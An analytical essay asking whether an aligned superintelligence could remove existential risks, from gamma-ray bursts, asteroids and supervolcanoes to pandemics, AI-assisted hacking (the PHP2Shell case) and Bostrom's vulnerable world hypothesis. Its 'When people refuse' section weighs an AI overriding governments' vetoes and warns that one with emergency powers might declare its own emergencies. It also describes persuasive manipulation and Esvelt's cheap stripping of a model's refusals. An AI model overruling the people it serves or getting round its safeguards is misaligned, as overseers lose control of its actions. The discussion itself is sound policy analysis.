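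This approach fails for merging neutron stars. They are only about 20 km across and give off little light, so a pair could merge without ever appearing in a catalogue. Such mergers add little risk. Piran and Jimenez put the chance of a lethal short burst in the past 500 million years at 2%. An AI might also be able to find the pairs from their gravitational waves. Two neutron stars due to merge in about 3,000 years orbit each other about every 200 seconds, and a large detector in space could pick up the waves they emit.

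### A shield made of ice

Ćirković and Vukotić (2016), in *Long-Term Prospects*, proposed blocking the radiation on its way to Earth. Engineers would break up an icy body from the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, and use electromagnetic fields to hold the pieces in a swarm between Earth and the star.

The fraction of gamma rays that passes through ice of thickness x is

e^(−μx),

where μ is 0.171 per centimetre for gamma rays of 0.1 million electronvolts (MeV) and 0.071 for those of 1 MeV. Blocking 90% therefore takes ln(10)/μ, or between 13 and 32 cm of ice. A disc this thick and twice as wide as Earth would contain as much ice as a ball with a radius of 25 to 34 km. It would weigh roughly 70 to 165 trillion tonnes.

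The world economy extracts about 100 billion tonnes of material a year, so the shield would equal 700 to 1,650 years of extraction at that rate. After the thousandfold growth in Binder's slowest scenario, it would equal a year or two. According to the 2005 simulations, however, blocking 90% of the gamma rays would only about halve the ozone loss. Twice as much ice would block 99% and cut the loss to about a quarter.

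Keeping the swarm in position is harder than gathering the ice. Earth moves around the Sun at 30 km/s, much faster than anything orbiting in the Kuiper Belt, so the swarm would cover the whole planet for only about seven minutes as it crossed the line between Earth and the star. To follow Earth for a year, it would have to change its velocity by a total of nearly 190 km/s. A swarm closer to Earth would be easier to keep aligned, but Ćirković and Vukotić preferred the outer Solar System because ice is plentiful there and stray fragments would be less of a hazard.

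The main obstacle is forecasting the explosion exactly, which Ćirković and Vukotić call essential. They accept that today's best simulations cannot do this, but see no reason in principle why future ones could not. They also consider removing some of the star's matter to prolong its life, but this would require interstellar travel and would have to begin long before the star was due to explode.

### Living with less ozone

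People could probably survive most bursts without a shield. The atmosphere stops the gamma rays, so nobody on the ground would need to shelter from the flash. Ćirković and Vukotić warn that cosmic rays from a very close burst might penetrate up to 3 km of rock, though they describe the danger from these particles as controversial. Magnetic fields would deflect many of the cosmic rays if the burst were more than about 3,300 light-years away.

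The remaining problem is about a decade of stronger ultraviolet light. Clothing and shade protect people, and ordinary glass blocks most UVB, so greenhouses could protect some crops. Nitrogen dioxide would dim sunlight by only a few per cent, mostly near the poles, so farming could continue. Foods that need no sunlight could make up part of any shortfall. If the burst struck over a pole, most of the ozone loss would stay in that hemisphere, and farms in the other hemisphere could help feed everyone.

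Restoring the ozone would be much harder. The ozone layer contains about 3 billion tonnes of ozone, so a 36% loss is more than a billion tonnes. Replacing it would achieve little while nitrogen oxides remained to destroy it. The conversion rates in the 2005 simulations imply that the middle burst would create about 140 million tonnes of nitric oxide, spread through hundreds of trillions of tonnes of air. Nobody has tested a way to remove the nitric oxide, and any method would have to work much faster than natural recovery, which takes a decade. There would be more reason to try after a nearby supernova, because cosmic rays could keep producing nitrogen oxides for centuries.

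### Settlements beyond Earth

Self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth would let humanity survive a disaster that made Earth uninhabitable, even one that nobody had foreseen. They would need to be far enough away to be out of the hazard's reach.

Gowanlock models a burst as two opposite cones, each 6,500 light-years long and about 2,600 light-years wide at its far end, with sides 0.2 radians (about 11.5°) from the centre line. Two settlements almost 13,000 light-years apart could both be in danger if one were at the far end of each cone. The table shows how far apart settlements must be for a single event never to reach both, and how long a spacecraft would take to travel that far.

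| Event | Separation in light-years | Journey at 10% of light speed | Journey at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernova dangerous within 65 light-years | 130 | 1,300 years | 13,000 years |
| Supernova dangerous within 160 light-years | 320 | 3,200 years | 32,000 years |
| Gamma-ray burst | 13,000 | 130,000 years | 1.3 million years |

At the rate Piran and Jimenez estimated, the chance of a dangerous burst striking Earth during the 130,000-year journey is about 1 in 5,500.

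A settlement on Mars would provide some protection much sooner. Any jet that hit Earth would hit Mars too, but Mars has almost no ozone to lose, so people there would already have to live and grow food behind shielding. By Ćirković and Vukotić's figures, a metre of granite lets through only about 1 in 160,000 gamma rays of 1 MeV. Anyone outside on the exposed side of the planet would probably die, but people underground could survive. The settlement would have to manage without supplies from Earth.

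If humanity kept founding new settlements, local disasters would become less and less likely to destroy them all before survivors could resettle the ones already lost. The risk of extinction could then fall steadily, as it must for humanity to survive indefinitely.

Distance would not protect people from an unaligned superintelligence, which could send spacecraft wherever humans can go. Settlements that relied on copies of the same AI would all be exposed to its faults. Settlers could also take a permanent tyranny with them, although rulers would struggle to control a colony if each message took thousands of years to arrive.

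### Vacuum decay

Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a tiny region could in theory drop to a lower state and trigger the same change in the space around it, a hypothetical event called vacuum decay. The resulting bubble would expand at nearly the speed of light, and atoms as we know them could not exist inside it.

Shields and shelters would be useless against a bubble of vacuum decay, which would arrive with almost no warning. If two settlements were 13,000 light-years apart, one could outlast the other by at most about 13,000 years. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a bubble that started more than about 16 billion light-years away would never reach Earth. This limit could protect settlements from a shared disaster only after cosmic expansion had carried them permanently out of one another's reach, which would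 take many billions of years.

If vacuum decay is possible at all, current theory suggests that the expected wait is vastly longer than the age of the universe. An AI could help make sure that no experiment triggers it, although cosmic ray collisions have not done so, even at higher energies than any accelerator can produce. No known measure could prevent spontaneous decay. If the vacuum is unstable, the second premise of the strong claim, that every risk has a measure that removes it, is probably false, but the risk is far too small to affect any practical decision.

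## Political and legal limits on prevention

The fourth premise of the strong claim is that the AI would have the means and permission to protect people. Automated industry might supply the means, but permission depends on governments, courts and voters. They sometimes have good reasons to refuse, for example because a protective technology can also do harm.

### The deflection dilemma

A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) argued that building such a system too early could make a catastrophic impact more likely.

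Sagan and Ostro put the natural chance of a globally catastrophic asteroid or comet impact at about 1 in 5,000 per century, so even a perfect defence cannot reduce the risk by more than that. If the chance that someone uses deflection technology to cause such an impact, deliberately or by accident, is higher than the natural chance, the defence does more harm than good. Sagan and Ostro could not calculate the chance of misuse but thought it was probably much higher than the natural risk. They pointed out that Hitler, near the end of the Second World War, had ordered the destruction of what his own people needed to survive.

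Steering a harmless asteroid into Earth is harder than deflecting a dangerous one, but Sagan and Ostro did not think it was orders of magnitude harder. They expected an ordinary deflection to take at least several nuclear explosions of up to 20 megatons each. By their calculation, about 60 megatons in total could make the asteroid 1991 OA hit Earth in 2070. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids of roughly that size, and only about one a century would pass close enough for an attacker to use. If astronomers catalogued all 2,000 or so, a known asteroid would pass that close every five years.

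The search for asteroids has since strengthened the argument. It has lowered the estimated chance of such an impact this century to about 1 in 100,000, so a much smaller chance of misuse would now outweigh the benefit of a defence system. An attacker could also use the catalogue of known asteroids to find those that pass close to Earth.

Sagan and Ostro supported the search but advised against building a deflection system until astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth. They expected decades of warning, so waiting would add almost no risk. This advice does not work for long-period comets, which can arrive within months of their discovery. Sagan and Ostro accepted that gap because they thought a defence against comets would be unaffordable and even more dangerous. The strong claim requires an AI to eliminate the risk from comets too, so the AI would have to keep spacecraft ready at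 all times. Sagan and Ostro specifically warned against such a "launch-ready armada".

### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, disputes that misuse is likely. Its *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that a large asteroid would be a poor weapon for almost any government. It would take months or years to arrive, and the political situation could change in the meantime. The weapon could be used only once, would be hard to hide, and might devastate the attacker's own country. A group that simply wanted to kill as many people as possible would find biological weapons much cheaper.

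Aiming an asteroid at Earth is also harder than deflecting one. If an asteroid is going to miss Earth by 50 Earth radii, a little less than the distance to the Moon, an attacker has to move it that far with an error of no more than about 2%. A defender facing a direct hit has to move the asteroid only a little more than one radius, and overshooting does no harm. Even after years of study, the estimate of how hard DART pushed Dimorphos is uncertain by about 9%. An attacker would therefore probably need several corrections, and anyone who noticed could push the asteroid away again.

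However, somebody would have to notice the changed orbit. The astronomer Caleb Scharf points out in Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?* that surveys focus on finding new asteroids and do not systematically recheck known ones for such changes. Sagan and Ostro also worried that an attacker could hide nuclear explosions behind the asteroid.

The reply is convincing for most governments in the near future. Founders Pledge admits that armed forces sometimes develop weapons with little military use, as the Soviet Union did with some biological weapons. It also admits that the danger may grow if people settle other planets. A colony on Mars could bombard Earth without ruining its own climate. The automated industry that would make defence affordable could do the same for an attack, though attackers would probably still have easier options.

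Refusing to build a planetary defence would not remove the danger either. Sagan and Ostro themselves expected large rockets, nuclear weapons and precise asteroid tracking to spread to many countries. If they do, a state could assemble a crude asteroid weapon even if nobody had built a defence, and a defence would be useful against such a weapon.

Open Forum's *Planet wars* proposes another response, which is to give a consortium of leading states the sole legal authority to deflect asteroids and to keep private companies out. Sagan and Ostro considered international control "wildly unrealistic" in 1994. Recent politics gives their view some support. In 2025 Dr Kendal, quoted by SpaceWar, cited cuts to NASA's funding as a reason not to rely on non-binding agreements and past cooperation.

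### Missions that move the danger

A deflection mission could cause harm even if everyone involved had good intentions. Astronomers can usually predict only that an asteroid will land somewhere along a narrow corridor across the Earth. A push that is too weak moves the impact point along this corridor, perhaps from one country to another, and endangers people whom the asteroid did not threaten before. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) calls this the "Real Deflection Dilemma."

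Countries along the corridor would therefore have reason to object. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, consider whether one of them could lawfully attack a launch site to stop a mission that would put its people in greater danger. International lawyers disagree about pre-emptive self-defence, but Byers and Boley think such a crisis is unlikely because countries would have time to talk while the spacecraft was being prepared.

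Boley and Byers had earlier applied this concern to scientific missions. In *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (2021), they argued that space agencies and companies should coordinate visits to asteroids such as Apophis, and in extreme cases severely restrict them, because an accident could lead to an impact.

If a mission moved an asteroid's impact from one country to another, the state that launched it would probably have to pay for the damage, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Legal experts working for the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which 18 space agencies prepare for asteroid threats, reached this conclusion (SMPAG, 2021). They also found that international law does not require a country to protect others from an asteroid. Byers and Boley disagree, citing a general duty to rescue people in distress. If SMPAG's experts are right, an AI that faithfully served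 one government could lawfully leave other countries unprotected.

### Nuclear explosions in space

Nuclear explosives may be the only practical way to deflect a large comet at short notice, but two treaties restrict them. One of them, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit, install them on other worlds or station them elsewhere in space. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) concluded that this ban covers a device meant only for asteroids, since it could also serve as a weapon. Byers and Boley find that debatable, comparing the device to a kitchen knife, which is not a weapon until somebody uses it as one. They also cite the lawyer James Green, who thinks a country could launch a device from Earth straight at an asteroid but could not station one in space.

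The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits any nuclear explosion in space, whatever its purpose. Byers and Boley list the United States, Russia, Britain and India as parties, but not China, France or North Korea. They argue that the ban has become customary law, which would bind China and France too.

In an emergency, a state could still try to justify a nuclear deflection in three ways.

| Justification | What it requires | Limitation |
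|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Any of the five permanent members can block it |
| Consent | Other states agree to the mission | States that object or stay silent can still complain |
| Necessity | The explosion is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger | It must not seriously harm other states' essential interests |

The legal defence of necessity is narrow. In a 2017 exercise, participants playing several states successfully used a nuclear device against an asteroid without first trying to deflect it by crashing a spacecraft into it. Byers and Boley think this would almost certainly have been illegal in reality. Still, the risk of later losing a court case is unlikely to stop any government from acting against an asteroid that would otherwise destroy the world.

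The law is a greater obstacle to preparation. Necessity requires a danger that states have clearly established, so it cannot justify testing nuclear deflection on a harmless asteroid or stationing nuclear devices in space in case a comet appears. Without those preparations, an attempt to stop a comet with six months' warning would rely on an untested method and a spacecraft that might not be ready. Governments could amend the treaties, but they would give up rules that have helped keep nuclear weapons out of space.

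Byers and Boley note that the veto could also stop a reckless mission, such as one that a government wants to launch before anyone has carefully assessed whether it would make the danger worse. Critics usually treat the veto as an obstacle to a necessary mission.

### Who may drill into a volcano

Scientists planned to drill a deep research borehole at Campi Flegrei, the caldera near Naples. Residents feared it would set off an eruption, and alarming news coverage added to their fears. The scientists held public meetings and presented data showing the risk was small, but the local authority withdrew the drilling licences as a precaution, according to Cassidy and colleagues.

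Drilling has gone ahead where planners involved the public and assessed the risks openly. Cassidy and colleagues cite a project at Unzen, in Japan, as an example of successful engagement. For the planned drilling into magma at Krafla, in Iceland, 58 experts rated the dangers and judged all of them acceptable with suitable precautions. But these projects are much smaller than any attempt to cool a supervolcano. People in Naples also had reason to be cautious despite the scientists' data, because they would have borne the danger if the scientists were wrong.

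The law prohibits the project that NASA's engineers designed to extract heat from the Yellowstone volcano. The volcano lies in a national park, where USGS says geothermal development is not allowed. Extracting heat would lower the pressure that drives the geysers and hot springs, and many would disappear. Congress could change the law, but it would have to decide that greater safety in the distant future was worth damaging places such as Old Faithful.

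Engineers also risk blame for eruptions they did not cause. People have blamed geothermal drilling for eruptions in the Philippines, including Pinatubo's in 1991, and it can be hard to prove that drilling did not cause an eruption. If engineers worked at ten volcanoes for 300 years, and each volcano naturally had a small eruption every 500 years on average, about six eruptions would happen during the work even if drilling had no effect.

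Most people also judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from not acting. Suppose a volcano has a 1 in 100 chance of a disastrous eruption over some period. A cooling project reduces the overall risk to 1 in 500, but half of the remaining risk comes from the project itself. An official who approved the project could be blamed for a catastrophe it caused, whereas few people would blame an official who did nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether this asymmetry is justified. Its defenders can argue that it is wrong to impose a new danger on people who have not agreed to it, even to protect a larger number. But doing nothing also leaves people exposed to a danger they never agreed to.

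National borders make the problem worse. A supereruption in New Zealand could ruin harvests around the world, but New Zealanders live closest to where the drilling would happen and would suffer most if it went wrong. Cassidy and colleagues ask whether the country that "owns" such a volcano should be solely responsible for it. If so, that country could refuse a project that would benefit everyone, or demand a large payment to agree. A global body could share the costs and offer compensation, but none currently has authority over volcanoes.

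The work at Lake Nyos shows that international cooperation is possible. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, oversaw the decision to release the gas. But the decision came soon after the disaster, so nobody needed persuading that the danger was real.

### Why rare disasters attract little money

Cassidy and colleagues estimate that spending several billion dollars a year to reduce the harm from large eruptions would be a good investment. They estimate that one such eruption would cost tens of trillions of dollars and that one occurs every 17,000 years on average. A $50 trillion loss every 17,000 years averages about $3 billion a year. Spending that much is worthwhile only if it prevents nearly all the loss or has other benefits, such as protection against smaller eruptions.

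They describe these eruptions as similar in size to Tambora's in 1815, but 17,000 years is the estimated interval for supereruptions, which are much larger. The University of Cambridge reports a one-in-six chance of a magnitude-seven eruption, about Tambora's size, in the next century, which is an average of one about every 550 years. Even if each cost only $2 trillion, the average loss would be about $3.6 billion a year, so the case for spending billions still holds despite the apparent mistake.

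Governments spend far less than this. Cassidy said that pandemics received $10 billion a year and volcanoes "next to nothing" (quoted in Gammon, 2022, *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes*).

Politicians have little to gain from spending on prevention. If supereruptions occur about once every 17,000 years, the chance of one during a four-year term is about 1 in 4,250. A leader who pays for protection will almost certainly leave office without having needed it, and voters will see only the cost. The benefits are also spread across the world. If a programme saves the world $3 billion a year, a country that would suffer 4% of the losses gains only about $120 million of that, so it has a reason to let others pay.

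More urgent problems also compete for the money. Sagan and Ostro calculated that asteroid impacts kill an average of 3,000 people a year over the long term, while smoking killed about 3 million a year in the early 1990s. Someone who cares only about expected deaths in the near future might reasonably fund a campaign against smoking first. The average leaves out all the future generations lost if an impact kills everyone, but Sagan and Ostro noted that anyone who makes this argument should also consider other threats to civilisation, some of which may be more likely.

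Asteroid surveys have done better, partly because they are cheap, need nobody's permission, and produce results within one scientist's career. Cooling a volcano has none of these advantages. If it takes 300 years, the project would span 75 four-year terms of government. Even if each government has only a 1% chance of cancelling it, the chance that none of them does is about 47%.

A project that earns money is more likely to last. The methane in Lake Kivu could be worth $42 billion over 50 years, so companies have a reason to keep extracting it whether or not the government cares about preventing a gas eruption. But profit can conflict with safety. Some scientists worry that water returned to the lake after the gas is removed could disturb the lake's layers and cause the eruption that extraction is supposed to prevent.

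### What an AI could improve

Cheaper protection would ease many of these political problems. If automated factories cut the cost of a global food reserve to a hundredth, governments would argue less about who should pay for it. Better engineering could also avoid some legal conflicts. For instance, with ten years' warning, a fleet of heavy spacecraft could deflect a kilometre-wide asteroid without nuclear explosives.

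Better forecasts would help people agree. If an AI could show exactly where an asteroid would land and how each possible push would change its path, governments would no longer have to negotiate over vague probabilities. A reliable forecast could also establish the clear danger that the law of necessity requires. Supereruptions would remain harder to forecast than asteroid impacts.

AI could make asteroid weapons easier to detect by repeatedly checking every known orbit. Governments might distrust a rival's system, but each could check the results with its own telescopes and AI. An attacker would then have to avoid detection by all of these governments.

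An AI might also find bargains that human negotiators miss. For example, a country that allowed drilling could receive guaranteed compensation, a share of the electricity and the right to stop the work if instruments detected certain warning signs. But a system far better than people at persuasion might manipulate them into agreeing, and consent is a useful safeguard only if people can understand the proposal and refuse it.

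Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a drilling project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing nearby residents but would, on average, save far more lives elsewhere. Whether the residents should have to accept that danger is a moral and political question. So is how much people today should pay to protect people who will live 10,000 years from now. An AI could advise on such questions, but if it settled them against people's wishes, it would go beyond carrying out their goals.

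### When people refuse

An AI that respects refusals may have to leave a preventable risk in place. Suppose a country refuses to let anyone cool its supervolcano, which has a 1 in 170,000 chance of a supereruption each year, the figure used earlier. If one supereruption in 50 would be an existential catastrophe, as Ord's figures imply, the existential risk is about 1 in 8.5 million a year.

The best argument for respecting the refusal is that an AI able to overrule any government would itself be dangerous. It might have subtly wrong goals, make a mistake that nobody could stop, or fall under the control of someone who wanted to rule permanently. As in Sagan and Ostro's comparison, using this power to cool the volcano would make humanity less safe if the power itself added more than a 1 in 8.5 million annual risk of existential catastrophe. Even if the AI used it to eliminate every natural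 hazard in Ord's table, the added risk would have to stay below about one in a million a year. Nobody knows how to show that such an AI would meet that limit.

By contrast, waiting 50 years for the country to change its mind adds only about a 1 in 170,000 chance of an existential catastrophe. Meanwhile, other countries can build food stores without its permission. Refusal can also protect people from the AI's errors, since residents may know something the AI has overlooked.

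The case for overruling a government that rejects a project is that its refusal exposes billions of foreigners and all future generations to a danger they did not choose. Cassidy and colleagues point out that even democracies sometimes override religious prohibitions to save lives. International law also allows the UN Security Council to impose decisions on states that disagree.

The argument for overriding a veto is much stronger in an emergency. If a ten-kilometre comet were six months from Earth and one government vetoed the only mission that could stop it, there would be no time to change anyone's mind. Most people would probably want the AI to act, and an AI that waited would be putting that government's wishes ahead of theirs. Defining an aligned AI as one that does what people intend does not settle whose intentions count when people disagree.

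People could agree on emergency powers in advance. For example, governments could authorise the AI to deflect any object that several independent observatories agreed was about to hit Earth, and require it to give up control of the spacecraft it used afterwards. This arrangement would depend on governments granting permission and the AI keeping to its limits. There is also a risk that an AI with such powers might decide for itself that other situations were emergencies.

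The low annual risk from most natural hazards is a reason for patience in preventing them. Patience could be harder to justify for human-made risks, which are much larger and can develop within days, but preventing those might require surveillance or a world government, which people would have stronger reasons to refuse.

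## Human-made risks

Ord estimates that engineered pandemics pose more than 300 times as much existential risk this century as all natural hazards combined. Human-made risks are also a harder test of the strong claim because, unlike an asteroid, someone planning an attack can study the defences and look for a way around them. An AI that makes people more capable may also make some of them more dangerous. If so, the first premise, that an aligned superintelligence adds no existential risk of its own, is false.

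### How an aligned AI could help

Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes in more detail the tools this might involve and recommends building the most useful ones early.

AI could reduce the risk of pandemics by screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody could buy the parts of a dangerous virus. It could also look for early signs of an outbreak and advise each person based on their own contacts. Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak of 100 people grows to about 2,500 in two weeks.

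To make vaccines available much sooner, an AI would have to speed up testing and manufacturing, not just design. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but no regulator authorised it until December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of that time.

AI could reduce the risk of war by helping countries reach agreements and check that each side keeps them. Suppose one country would accept a limit of 300 missiles or fewer, and its rival would accept 200 or more. Any limit from 200 to 300 would suit both, but neither wants to reveal how far it would go. An AI that both countries trusted could hear their positions in confidence and propose 250. Forethought also suggests AI arms inspectors, which could report whether a country was keeping to a treaty without revealing its other military secrets. Each country would have to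 trust that the other had not tampered with the AI, which may be as hard as trusting a human inspector.

In a crisis, an aligned AI could forecast the consequences of each option for a leader who has only hours to decide. It could also help defend against hostile AI by protecting computer systems from intrusion, making powerful models harder to steal, and speeding up research on how to control them.

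Forethought proposes these tools but reports no trials of them. The AI systems that Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch tested in 2026 were weaker at judgement than at clearly defined work. This is discouraging both for automated safety research and for advising a leader in a nuclear crisis. The strongest practical evidence comes from computer security, where AI helped researchers find serious flaws in widely used software.

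Some of the tools could also do harm. Forethought warns that they might help a small group take and keep power. Tools that let a government commit itself to carrying out a threat could start a race to extort concessions from others.

### Nielsen's objection

The physicist Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that making AI do what people want would not make humanity safe. His argument runs as follows:

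1. A superintelligence is useful largely because it understands the world deeply.
2. Deep understanding can serve both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to modern semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons.
3. An AI that helps its users will therefore give many more people the ability to build terrible weapons, unless it refuses some requests.
4. Refusals will not hold for long, because somebody will build or modify an AI that does not refuse.
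5. Some people will use such an AI to cause mass death, or to gain power over others at great risk to everyone.
6. Alignment makes AI more attractive to customers and governments, so work on alignment also brings these dangers closer.

For the fourth step, Nielsen cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars modifying a freely available model to make it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Armed forces and some open-source developers would also want systems without the restrictions in consumer products. Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems are easier to build, because understanding reality is a clear goal, whereas people disagree about what an AI should refuse.

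Nielsen's example for the fifth step is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Its leaders moved from predicting the end of the world to trying to bring it about. They made the nerve gas sarin and carried out several chemical and biological attacks, killing dozens of people. Few such groups have been even this competent, and Nielsen fears that AI would give them the skills they lack.

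For the last step, Nielsen points to a training method that uses human feedback to make language models more helpful and polite. Its inventors wanted to make AI safer, but it also helped ChatGPT succeed, which intensified the race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he badly hopes he is wrong.

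He does not deny that AI could escape human control, or that alignment is needed. He compares alignment to arm strength in swimming, which a swimmer needs but can't win a race with alone. He uses "existential risk" loosely, to include disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people. Humanity could recover from many of these, so his examples are better evidence that the risk of global catastrophe is growing than that the risk of extinction is.

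### Restricting what AI will do

The most direct reply to Nielsen is to reject his fourth step. Under the definition used here, an aligned AI can follow its designers' wishes over a user's, so it could refuse to help a cult and still be aligned. Designers could also tell it not to develop any technology that existing institutions cannot control.

This works only if nearly every sufficiently capable AI has such restrictions. Suppose 20 organisations each have a model that could design a catastrophic weapon, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing control of an unrestricted copy. The chance that at least one copy escapes is about 33% in the first year and 98% within ten years. If better security cuts each organisation's chance to 0.1% a year, the ten-year figure falls to 18%. Limiting such models to fewer organisations would reduce it further, but would also concentrate power.

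Restrictions can also apply to materials and equipment, since someone with a design for a virus still has to make it. Nielsen considers controls on synthesis equipment, together with police and intelligence work, part of the best answer to his argument. He accepts that responding to problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions and expects it to keep working in the short term, but he doubts it will work later if AI advances faster than institutions can adapt.

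### Defence against attack

A second reply is that although more people will be able to attack, defences will improve even faster. An example with invented numbers shows how much faster they would have to improve. Suppose ten groups could build a weapon capable of ending humanity, each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, and defences stop 99% of attempts. The annual risk is 10 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. If AI raises the number of capable groups to 1,000 and defences improve to stop 99.9% of attempts, the risk rises to about 1 in 100, because there are a hundred times as many attempts and defences fail only a tenth as often. To keep the risk at 1 in 1,000, defences would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

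Defence can also cost far more than attack. One person can start a fire at no cost, while Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. Those losses came after people had had thousands of years to develop protections. But the example also shows that a rich society can live with a cheap means of destruction if each use does limited damage.

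### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent case shows AI helping both attackers and defenders. PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Two flaws in it, known together as PHP2Shell, allowed an attacker to run commands on a server without logging in. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10.

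*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but they went unfixed because nobody knew how to exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to work out how, and told the foundation that maintains PHP. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did.

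The maintainers released a fix on 21 October, after details leaked before the planned announcement. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October and reports "mass activity" soon after the fix came out. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a suspected China-linked group used AI to help take over 25 servers and entered a network affiliated with the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, describes what appears to be the same campaign, counts 24 compromised firewalls and reports targets in four countries.

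Even so, the disaster many feared did not happen. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* draws a distinction that may explain Arghire's "mass activity", since many attempts can produce few break-ins. Whittaker judged on 30 October that defenders had largely averted mass hacking. Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. That is hard to settle because a successful defence and a false alarm can look much the same afterwards.

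The fix did not end the problem. In November, researchers disclosed another flaw that reopened the same route of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). Many servers also run old versions of PHP.

The case supports the weaker claim that AI can reduce risk, because defenders with AI found out how dangerous the bugs were and had months to prepare a repair. It is poor evidence for the strong claim, because some attackers still got through. A website defence that lets through 25 break-ins is a success, but a defence against a weapon that needs to work only once must stop every attack.

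### From software to biology

Biological defences are slower to develop and harder to distribute.

| | Flaw in software | New pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the weakness | Often shows programmers what to repair | May not suggest any treatment |
| Testing the remedy | Mostly on computers | Trials in human volunteers |
| Distributing it | Copies cost almost nothing | Factories must make billions of doses, and people must accept them |
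| Harm before it arrives | Often reversible, if there are backups | Deaths are permanent |

The first difference is probably the most important. When Calif's researchers showed how to attack PHP, the maintainers could fix the code. If an AI showed how to make a deadly virus, nobody could change the human immune system in response, and the design would be dangerous if it leaked. Searching for weaknesses before attackers do is therefore much riskier in biology than in software.

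Software that screens DNA orders is an exception, because companies can update it almost as quickly as a website. The PHP case is a reasonable guide to that part of biological defence, including its main weakness, that some companies may not install the update.

Masks and air filters are another exception, since they can work against a virus that nobody has identified. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, blocking slightly more than two-thirds of transmissions ends the epidemic. A virus as contagious as measles, with about 15 new infections per case, requires blocking 93%. An AI with automated factories could equip every building in advance, which may be the best hope for a defence that improves faster than attack.

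### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nielsen's objection builds on an idea from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but it has no way to undo an invention.

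Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have rediscovered it, and they could not have removed all the materials. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, and that it was luck that real bombs turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

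Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably settle the most serious conflicts between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

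Bostrom defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Such a disaster would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Some vulnerabilities involve countries or large populations rather than lone attackers. A weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever country strikes first, so that each is afraid to wait. Or a profitable activity might do slight damage each time but ruin the world if millions of people do it.

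### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom thinks the world could protect itself against most "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, only with extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss more than eight, which would be too many if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions.

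Nick Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A superintelligence might watch more accurately and reveal less to officials, but wrongly flagging even one innocent person in 10,000 would mean flagging 800,000 people. If one person in a million were a real attacker, that would be about 100 innocent people flagged for every attacker.

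Policing within countries would fail if one country refused to take part, so Bostrom adds a global authority that could compel every state to comply. It could be an international institution or a dominant superpower. He also thinks much of the system might have to exist before the black ball appears, since governments could have only days to respond.

The main objection is that these powers could make a tyranny permanent. A government that sees everything can stop a rebellion before it begins, and a world government has no foreign rivals to defeat it or to show its citizens a better way to live. Bostrom acknowledges these dangers and says he is giving one reason for surveillance and world government, without judging whether they would be desirable overall.

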